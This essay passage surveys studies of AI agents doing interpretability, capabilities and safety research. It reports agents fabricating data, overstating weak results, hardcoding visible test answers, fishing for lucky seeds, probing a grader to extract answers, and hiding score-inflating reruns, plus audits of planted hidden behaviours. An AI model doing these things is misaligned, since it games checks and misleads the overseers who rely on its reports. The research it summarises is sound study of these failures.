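Agents that searched more didn't reliably get better results. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 test texts per task and Kimi K3 wrote 39, yet Kimi scored higher overall. The benchmark ranked models in mostly the same order as a general index of model ability (rank correlation 0.80), so general progress in AI will probably make agents better at this work even if nobody trains them for it. The same progress should also help with capabilities research.

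### Explaining a circuit

Explaining a circuit is harder than choosing a feature, because the agent has to work out what each part does and how the parts fit together. Haklay and colleagues' agent explained published circuits, but it could have remembered the published answers, which were sometimes wrong. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids these problems by using 84 small networks that other researchers had built from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. Those researchers had retrained the networks to make their weights look more natural but kept the same circuits, so the original program shows what each part is for.

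The agent, HyVE, receives a circuit and studies one part at a time. It writes code to observe the part, proposes a function for it and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE proposes another function. Finally, it gives each part one of five general labels, describes the part's role in words and works out what the whole circuit computes.

At best, the agent labelled 79 percent of parts correctly, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and summarised 83 percent of circuits correctly, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because 72 of the 163 parts have the same label, so always guessing that label would score 44 percent. On the written descriptions, which are closer to what a researcher wants, no model scored above 0.59 out of 1. The circuits were also very simple, averaging fewer than two parts each.

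The stronger models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis and went wrong when they tested it. Some of their plans were incomplete, some of their code crashed and some hypotheses remained unresolved. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52 percent of its code ran without an error, compared with 93 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better coding models will probably fix the crashes. Incomplete plans may be harder to fix, because code can run without errors even when the agent has left out an important test.

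Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model. Claude explained eight parts correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. This suggests that the approach isn't limited to artificial networks, but other researchers had already published an account of the circuit, so some of the explanations may have come from the models' training data.

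### Research without a test suite

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes how the company used agents for everyday interpretability work in 2025. In an early trial, staff gave their agent Scribe the DNA model Evo 2, an SAE for that model, and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One feature it found responded to DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found this feature and included it in the Evo 2 preprint.

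Scribe turned a very vague request into a result that specialists had considered worth publishing. The preprint could have been in its training data, which may have helped. Agents' broad knowledge is also useful for this kind of work. A machine learning specialist might not recognise TAA, TAG and TGA as the signals that end a protein-coding sequence, but an agent will.

Goodfire contrasts this work with software engineering, where an agent can add a feature, run the test suite and keep fixing the code until it passes. An experiment has no test suite to show that it is finished or that its conclusion is right. The company's agents tended to be too optimistic. When one couldn't download a dataset, it made up data that followed the trend it expected. Agents described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" and emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. They also took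 100 percent accuracy for a breakthrough when a bug in the code had produced it.

Goodfire reduced these problems by having a second AI criticise the first one's work. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. The company expected many of the errors to disappear as models improved, and some probably have, but in 2026 GLM-5.2 made much the same kind of mistake with its own control text.

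The company also found that experiments have two advantages over software. If five agents write the same software, most of their effort is wasted, but five agents studying the same open question may try different approaches, and if they reach the same answer, that is some evidence for it. Unreviewed experiments do less harm than unreviewed code, because researchers can carry on with related questions without relying on the unreviewed results. Both advantages apply to capabilities experiments too.

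### Do tools for looking inside a model help agents?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Karvonen and colleagues for its finding that current tools give agents no clear gains. Their system explains odd behaviour by editing prompts. In one example, Gemma-3-27B described a short function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After an agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had misled the model.

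To test the tools, the researchers gave another agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The agent could use one of three tools up to five times. It could question an activation oracle, look up active SAE features, or use a natural-language autoencoder, which puts the model's internal activity into words. None of the tools improved its predictions, whether the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each one.

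The tools' output often changed the agent's answer, but it misled the agent about as much as it helped. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases where an edit did change the behaviour.

This is good evidence against three particular tools, but the survey's wording is broader. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent intervene on the model, for example by ablation or steering, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. They accept that internal tools matter most where no edit to the prompt can check the answer, but argue that failure on checkable questions is a bad sign for the harder ones. I think they are right about these tools, since an agent that can't use them to explain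 a coding mistake probably can't use them to explain a hidden motive.

Similar tools had done better in earlier tests, where agents looked for behaviours that researchers had planted in a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour is easier to spot because it shows up as a concept that isn't in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is often in the prompt already, so it doesn't stand out.

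Even with planted behaviours, the benefit of internal tools depends on how the researchers planted the behaviours. In *AuditBench* (2026), five internal tools raised an agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models that had learned their hidden behaviour from invented documents. On another group, the success rate stayed at about 34 percent. For some models, nine of the twelve tools in the study made the agent do worse. The most successful tools helped the agent question the model without examining its internals.

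Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Pando* that some tools for examining a model's internals do help. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the others. The researchers also trained some models to explain their rule truthfully and others to explain it falsely.

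For models with no training in explaining themselves, agents that saw only the ten decisions were right 75.0 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 79.7 percent when agents also used relevance patching (RelP), a gradient-based method that estimates how much the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A simpler gradient method also helped, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for a reason worked better than any tool for examining their internals.

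The difference seems to come from what the tools measure. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56 percent of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2 percent or less of the variation in the SAE-based scores. The other tools mostly picked up which fact was which, and the agent could already see that in the prompt. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' result, since their tools also described what the model was representing but revealed little about what affected its output. It can't be the whole explanation, because circuit tracing is supposed to measure influence too. Zhong and colleagues think agents might get more from circuit tracing if researchers found a better way to present its results.

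### Improving a method against a score

The same researchers then asked a coding agent, Claude Code, to build a better interpretability agent for this prediction task. It tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for about $600. On average, each variant took about 20 minutes and cost less than $8, similar to the small capabilities experiments described earlier. People kept the process running and offered general encouragement, but gave no advice about methods. The coding agent could test its ideas only on the car-buying models that gave no explanations. The researchers checked its improvements on two other tasks and on models that gave false explanations.

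| Setting | Simple gradient method | RelP | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car buying, used for development | 76.8 ± 3.9 | 80.7 ± 3.7 | 82.7 ± 3.3 |
| Other tasks | 78.4 ± 2.7 | 79.2 ± 2.5 | 80.6 ± 2.5 |
| Models with false explanations | 77.6 ± 2.2 | 78.7 ± 2.1 | 79.5 ± 2.1 |

The numbers are percentages of correct predictions, with 90 percent confidence intervals. In the development setting, the final agent beat RelP by 2 points. If the errors in the two figures were independent, the uncertainty in that gain would be

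√(3.7² + 3.3²) ≈ 5 points

either way, so the true gain could easily be zero. The real uncertainty may be smaller, because both agents faced the same models and saw the same decisions. On the other hand, the coding agent had chosen the best of many variants in this setting, and some of the winner's lead was probably luck.

The gains in the two settings outside development are a fairer test, and they are only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The final agent was also better than RelP at identifying which facts a rule used, with F1 gains of 4.9 points in development and 3.0 and 1.9 points in the other two settings. The improvement was probably real but small.

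Much of that improvement may have little to do with looking inside the model. The coding agent added RelP, which other researchers had already published. Its other successful changes were generating candidate rules with a program, prompting the agent to check its answer in a structured way, and formatting the information more compactly. These three changes would help an agent infer a rule from examples even without access to the network. More than 45 other attempts, including some with SAE features and attention weights, were discarded, and none revealed a new source of information about the model's decisions. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can do competent engineering on an interpretability pipeline at low cost.

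Agents have made larger gains when they could redesign the model that needed explaining. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), coding agents designed statistical models to predict a number from a table of data and to be easy for another AI to understand. Explaining an existing neural network is a different problem because the researcher can't change the computation.

The coding agents tried to improve both the accuracy of a model's predictions on 65 datasets and the share of tests that GPT-4o passed when it read only the model's printed description. In some tests, for example, GPT-4o had to work out what the model would predict for a given input. The agents could see the results of 43 tests, and the researchers held back another 157. GPT-4o passed 17 percent of the held-out tests with TabPFN, the most accurate existing model in the comparison, and 71 percent with HingeEBM,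 a new design that was nearly as accurate.

In a separate task, the researchers gave ten of the new models to four data-analysis agents, which raised the agents' average scores on a set of realistic problems by between 8 and 73 percent. The strongest agent gained the least. An AI judge gave the scores, with analyses by human experts to compare against.

Some of the coding agents cheated by writing the answers to the 43 visible tests into their models' descriptions, although they were told not to. Those models did much worse on the held-out tests, which revealed the cheating.

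A held-out test could miss a subtler problem. HingeEBM's printed equation reduces each variable's effect to a single slope, but the model predicts with a more complicated function. A reader who trusts the equation will usually get about the right answer without learning how the model reached it. This is a reasonable trade-off for Singh and colleagues, who wanted descriptions useful for data analysis. In interpretability research, the equation would be an unfaithful explanation, and an agent that optimised a similar score for explanations of neural networks might well find the same shortcut.

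### New findings and new methods

*Mechanist* comes closer to open-ended research because its agents propose their own hypotheses. Its developers tested it on reproducing experiments from 16 published papers and found it more reliable than Claude Code and an earlier AI-scientist system. Its hypotheses were also rated higher for novelty, impact and testability.

In one project, Mechanist studied how language models handle people's beliefs. Suppose a model reads that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Some models answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked where James thinks it is. Mechanist ranked the attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, by their importance for the two kinds of question, then disabled the most important ones.

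Disabling one head reduced the model's accuracy about people's beliefs from 86 to 34 percent. Disabling three other heads reduced its accuracy about the facts from 78 to 21 percent, but raised its accuracy about beliefs to 100 percent. The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed in either case. These results suggest that the three heads steer the model towards its stored knowledge, and that without them it repeats whatever belief it was just given.

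The finding is specific and supported by causal evidence, and a human researcher could reasonably have published it. Mechanist made it by ranking and ablating heads, both established techniques. Its developers also chose which projects to present, so we can't tell from the four case studies how often it produces findings this good.

Another of Mechanist's findings was behavioural and didn't require looking inside a model. Researchers already knew that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. Mechanist trained a model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, kept only the answers that a filter judged safe, and trained a second model on them. The second model gave unsafe answers to 48.6 percent of questions that combined text and images, compared with 18.3 percent for a model trained on safe answers from a normal model.

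To invent an interpretability method, an agent would have to find a new kind of information in a network or a new way to extract it. One of Scribe's trials may come close, as it identified a direction in an image model's weights that researchers could use to remove some unwanted memorisation. Goodfire calls the result surprisingly useful but doesn't compare it with existing methods, so it is hard to tell how new it was.

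The search in *Pando* was a more direct attempt, and it found nothing fundamentally new. But it lasted about a day, while a human team might work on the same problem for months. It cost $600 and took place in early 2026, before the release of much stronger models. Relying on a score may also have limited the search, because a new kind of method often works badly at first, and an agent that keeps only the changes that raise its score may discard the method before learning how to make it work.

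## How well do AI agents do capabilities research and other research with a fixed score?

In capabilities research, AI agents are very good at improving something through many small changes when a program scores each one. They are much less reliable when success requires a new idea, or when someone has to judge whether a study answers its question. The pattern is much the same in AI safety research. Whether a task has a fixed score, meaning an automatic score that people choose before the work starts, may therefore predict an agent's success better than the task's field does.

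### Making a program faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

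The 52-fold result depends heavily on how much slack there was in the original code, so it doesn't mean that Claude does research 52 times as fast. People have already removed most of the slack from programs that matter to them. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of a real language model by 1 percent. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* collects similar results. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11 percent. Another system made a kernel used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. In the NanoGPT speedrun, 77 records have brought the training time down to 1.4 minutes, and contributors credit AI systems with helping on four recent improvements.

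*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest with newer models. The agents had to train a network as quickly as possible, on a single processor, to recognise small images with 94 percent accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the best existing solution. Claude Fable 5 beat it, but also stood out for specification gaming, or meeting the letter of a task in a way its designers didn't intend.

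METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured how much time researchers save, more directly than a program's speed-up does. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Every participant had an AI, so this measures only the gain from using a better one.

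### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work and estimates how often coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers completed tasks without human help. Between August and mid-October 2026, the estimated success rate was 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent for those that involved writing code to run and serve models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

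| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of this improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Researchers' choices also affect the comparison between types of task, because the tasks weren't assigned at random. They may trust agents with only the simpler monitoring jobs but give them much harder problems in serving.

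OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they complained of "AI slop" and said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These few interviews suggest that agents have started to supply ideas as well as labour, but they can't establish how much the agents contributed.

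### Inventing a training method

Owen and Bye tested how well AI agents could invent a post-training method. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, giving each model 3,000 processor-hours and no internet access. They then compared the gain with that from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

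On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower, and Sol had raised its score by rerunning nearly identical experiments. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and excluded the reruns, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that seemed to come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is effectively no gain.

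Both models knew that rerunning experiments would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both models also described in detail mechanisms in their methods that had little effect, so a person would have to check everything before using any of it.

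The agents failed partly because they had trouble making a good idea work, even when they didn't have to think of it. By the time Owen and Bye finished, two newer models had come out that seemed to remember the SDPO paper. One, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. The other, Claude Fable 5.1, began to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

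This is one method, and another might have been easier to rediscover. Owen and Bye also think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### Two papers for their authors to grade

In Owen and Bye's test, the agents knew which number to improve. The agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had no such target. The test used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but weren't yet public. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for predicting values in tables of data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a publishable paper. It had $3,000 to spend on AI use, separate credits for experiments, and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the result as they would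 a conference submission.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the original authors took. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had put together by hand or made up, and presented the negative results as real findings. In both cases, the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished hours early, with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

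AI reviewers gave the agents feedback over dozens of rounds of revision. They never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So an agent can be told that its research isn't good enough and still be unable to improve it.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably didn't cause them, though stronger models have appeared since.

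A larger test in November gave a similar result. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 25 machine learning research problems in which agents have 12 hours and must devise their own experiments and metrics. All five models tested fell short of the target.

Anthropic has more encouraging evidence about research judgment. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from Anthropic's best model better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly, so this doesn't show that Claude generally has better judgment than its researchers.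 Suggesting a next step is also easier than recognising, after days of work, that the whole approach has failed.

### A weak teacher for a strong student

Agents have done far better on safety research when they had a score to improve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them the problem of supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisor. A small language model plays the supervisor. It labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the researcher has to use those labels to train a model with about eight times as many parameters. The score is the share of a performance gap that the method recovers:

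(trained student − weak teacher) / (student with correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher judges 60 percent of cases correctly, and the student would reach 80 percent if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 64.6 percent scores 0.23, and one that gets it to 79.4 percent scores 0.97.

The percentages in the example are invented, but the scores are real and come from a task about which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents could try anything, whereas the researchers only adapted existing methods.

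Some of the methods the agents tried came from interpretability. One, which scored 0.93, used a probe to search the student's internal activity, without labels, for a direction that separated true answers from false ones. The method gave more weight in training to examples where the probe and the teacher agreed. The agent didn't have to explain what the direction represented, because the score depended only on the student's answers.

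The agents improved much faster when each one started with a different, loosely described research direction. Otherwise, they soon settled on a few approaches. Writing a detailed list of ideas in advance worked badly because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice and the agents did better when they could react to early results.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to the test as often as they liked but couldn't see the correct ones. An agent could work out the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. Other agents trained models from many random seeds, kept the one that scored best by chance and built on it. In a coding task, agents ran the programs they were meant to judge, so they no longer needed the teacher or student model.

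The best method also worked on new tasks in mathematics and coding, after some adjustment of its settings. Another worked in mathematics but failed in coding, where it depended on a skill the student lacked. The unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used a third method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. This method relied on Sonnet's own judgments of which response was better, and these were a weak signal. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting these judgments was too crude. The trial suggests that results on small models may not transfer, but we can't infer from it whether the 0.97 method would have worked.

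### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the same approach to ten known faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results as they went. The agents tried to close the gap to a perfect score on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40 percent.

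For all ten faults, the top method outperformed the original model on a held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. But the human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. It does show how much an agent gains when it can easily try again.

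Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors it trained on. At $150 an hour, the two people in the weak-teacher project would have cost $16,800 for seven eight-hour days, nearly as much as the agents' total cost. On that assumption, the agents recovered four times as much of the gap for about the same money.

Starting an agent from a human idea made no clear difference. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although varied directions had helped in the weak-teacher project. The newer agents had a shared survey of the literature, which may already have given them enough ideas to choose from.

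The fixes may have done more damage than the headline result indicates. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A company would be reluctant to release a model with a loss that large.

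Cheating was rarer than in the weak-teacher project, partly because another AI had to approve each method's code before the agent could train with it. A later check found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 methods, and two-thirds of those attempts were reruns in the hope of a lucky score.

In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution scored 65 percent in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released model, with all of Anthropic's training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 developed its solutions using the same kind of conversation used for the final score, so the result is weaker evidence than a held-out test would provide. Still, the result suggests that agents can avoid some transfer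 problems by working on the large model from the start.

AI agents may get fewer attempts at harder faults, some of which may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Chen and colleagues worry that, in that case, alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Does the score matter more than the field?

If the field mattered most, agents should do about equally well across capabilities tasks, whether or not those tasks have a fixed score. The results so far look different:

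| Project | Field | Fixed score the agent could check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Capabilities | Yes | 52 times as fast; a skilled person reaches 4 |
| Inventing a training method | Capabilities | Yes | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Weak teacher, strong student | Safety | Yes | 97% of the gap; two researchers reached 23% |
| Ten alignment failures | Safety | Yes | Beat the human ideas on all seven faults compared |
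| Improving SAEs on an artificial model | Interpretability | Yes | F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 |
| Choosing an SAE feature | Interpretability | No | Best agent 65.8, experts 85.6 |
| Two unpublished papers | Machine learning | No | Both rejected |
| FrontierML | Machine learning | No | All five models below target |

All the clear successes had a score that the agent could check, and they came from three different fields. The capabilities rows include both the most impressive result and one of the worst. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the projects used different models and set very different standards for success, from beating a person's single attempt to matching one of the best recent methods. Researchers also tend to give agents a fixed score when experiments are short and cheap, which would help the agents even without the score.

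A score isn't enough for agents to succeed, since the agents in Owen and Bye's test had one and failed. They started from a strong method that left few easy gains. In the weak-teacher project, by contrast, the best human result left three-quarters of the gap open, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose models with a lot of room to improve. OpenAI's figure for serving code also doesn't fit the idea that a score is enough, since a program can test whether such code works and how fast it runs. This may be partly because code for a real product has to meet requirements that a simple score leaves out. Wen and colleagues mention efficient use of hardware and compatibility with a company's existing systems.

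AI agents also do well at some work without a fixed score. Anthropic estimates, using Claude as the judge, that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. This task had no fixed score, but anyone could check whether the crashes stopped.

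So the better predictor of an agent's success is probably how easily it can check whether an attempt worked, combined with how many possible attempts would work. Attempts at writing faster kernels, or at building SAEs when the answer is known, are easy to check, and many of them would work. Explanations of an unfamiliar circuit are hard to check, and few attempts to invent a method that beats a strong rival would succeed.

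### A matched comparison

Nobody has yet published a study that gives the same agents interpretability and capabilities tasks of matched difficulty. Benchmark designers usually work within one field and report results in its own units, so a program that runs 52 times as fast can't be compared directly with an F1 score that rises by 0.09. Researchers could compare tasks by how long they take human experts, but they would have to recruit experts in both fields and pay them to do every task. Interpretability also has few tasks with trustworthy answers that aren't already in models' training data.

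A fair study could start with pairs of tasks that use the same small models and the same amount of computing:

| Kind of task | Interpretability | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Make a circuit-finding program faster without changing its results | Make a training program faster without raising its final loss |
| Quality | Train an SAE that preserves more of a model's performance with the same number of active features | Train a small model to a lower test loss with the same computing |
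| Diagnosis | Find a rule that researchers planted in a model | Find a fault that researchers planted in a training run |
| Open question | Answer the question of an unpublished interpretability paper | Answer the question of an unpublished paper on training |

The first three pairs have a fixed score, and the original authors would grade the last pair. Experts would first try each task without AI. The researchers would then set a target for each task that takes a typical specialist about eight hours to reach, so that the two tasks in each pair are equally hard for people. They would then recruit new specialists from each field and randomly choose who may use AI. They would check every final result on new data, because otherwise an agent that reached the target by picking a lucky random seed would count as fast.

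For each field, the speed-up S is the typical time without AI divided by the typical time with it. The number of interest is

R = S_interpretability / S_capabilities

If R is 1, AI helps both fields equally. The example with Amodei's dates would need R above 2.5, assuming that a speed-up on these tasks carries over to the whole field. If R is close to 1 on the scored tasks and falls on the open questions, whether a task has a score affects AI's usefulness more than which field it belongs to, and the lack of a score reduces AI's usefulness more in interpretability than in capabilities research.

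Such a study would be expensive but possible. It has four groups, with and without AI in each field. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given R at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

n = (2.8 × 2σ / ln R)²

people, where σ measures how much the logarithm of working time varies between them. Take σ = 0.7, an assumed value at which a person one standard deviation slower than average takes twice as long. Detecting an R of 2.5 would then require about 19 people in each group, or 76 in all. At eight hours each and $150 an hour, they would cost about $91,000. Detecting an R of 1.5 would require 376 people and cost about $450,000. Separate estimates for scored tasks and open questions would double these numbers, and differences between individual tasks would raise them further.

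The tasks would also have to stay hard enough for new models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If an agent finishes both halves of a pair in a few minutes, people will spend most of the recorded time reading the instructions, and R will be close to 1 whatever the true difference is.

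A drawback of matching is that it removes any difference in the mix of work each field contains. If most interpretability research consists of open questions and most capabilities research consists of tasks with a score, AI could speed up capabilities research much more even if R is 1 on every pair. To measure that, the researchers would need a second set of tasks, drawn at random from what people in each field did last month.

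## Which field looks easier to automate when all the features are weighed?

No one has run a matched study, so the closest thing to an overall comparison is a scoring exercise by Jan Wehner, a technical governance researcher who used to work on interpretability. In January 2026, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rated ten research areas on seven features that affect how much AI could speed them up. Interpretability came out slightly ahead of pretraining research and behind the other four capabilities areas. It trailed two of those four by so little that modest changes to the ratings could reverse the order.

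### Two worlds and ten research areas

Wehner begins with two imagined futures. In World 1, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, and one year brings advances comparable to those between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research needs new concepts and has few clear signs of success, so AI doesn't speed it up much until 2032. In World 2, AI helps safety researchers solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability in 2030. Capabilities progress still depends mostly on huge increases in compute, so the extra AI labour doesn't speed it up much until 2032.

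Wehner forecasts the order in which research areas will reach a tenfold speed-up compared with today. Such a speed-up doesn't require full automation, because AI could also take over the most laborious tasks or improve the quality of the research. Wehner gives no dates and says the conclusions would be roughly the same for any speed-up between 2x and 30x.

Five of the ten areas are safety research: interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), AI control (getting safe work out of AI that may be misaligned) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The five capabilities areas are pretraining algorithms, post-training, data generation, training efficiency (including the cost of running models) and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

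Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 the most favourable to automation:

- Task length: how short the tasks are, once researchers have divided them as far as is useful.
- Engineering: how far the work relies on routine engineering rather than new insights.
- Data: how many papers and open codebases an AI could learn from.
- Feedback: how easily researchers can tell success from failure.
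- Compute: how far progress depends on labour rather than on processing power.
- Scheming: how little a misaligned AI would be expected to sabotage the work or hold back effort.
- Incentive: how much AI companies want to automate the area.

| Factor | Weight | Interpretability | Pretraining | Post-training | Data generation | Training efficiency | Agent scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
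| Task length | 1.0 | 7.62 | 3.12 | 5.00 | 6.12 | 6.12 | 7.50 |
| Engineering | 1.5 | 4.56 | 6.12 | 6.75 | 8.86 | 6.23 | 7.50 |
| Data | 0.2 | 4.88 | 7.75 | 7.00 | 6.38 | 7.00 | 5.88 |
| Feedback | 2.5 | 3.88 | 7.50 | 7.38 | 6.00 | 9.12 | 7.50 |
| Compute | 2.5 | 7.88 | 2.12 | 4.38 | 3.88 | 5.25 | 6.62 |
| Scheming | 0.4 | 2.00 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Incentive | 0.5 | 3.88 | 9.38 | 9.38 | 9.00 | 9.12 | 8.75 |
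| Score | | 5.53 | 5.37 | 6.21 | 6.22 | 7.09 | 7.35 |

An area's score is the weighted average of its ratings. The weights add up to 8.6, so the score for interpretability is

(1.0 × 7.62 + 1.5 × 4.56 + 0.2 × 4.88 + 2.5 × 3.88 + 2.5 × 7.88 + 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 3.88) / 8.6 = 47.58 / 8.6 ≈ 5.53

The other safety areas range from 4.04 for alignment theory to 5.93 for dangerous-capability tests. The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45.

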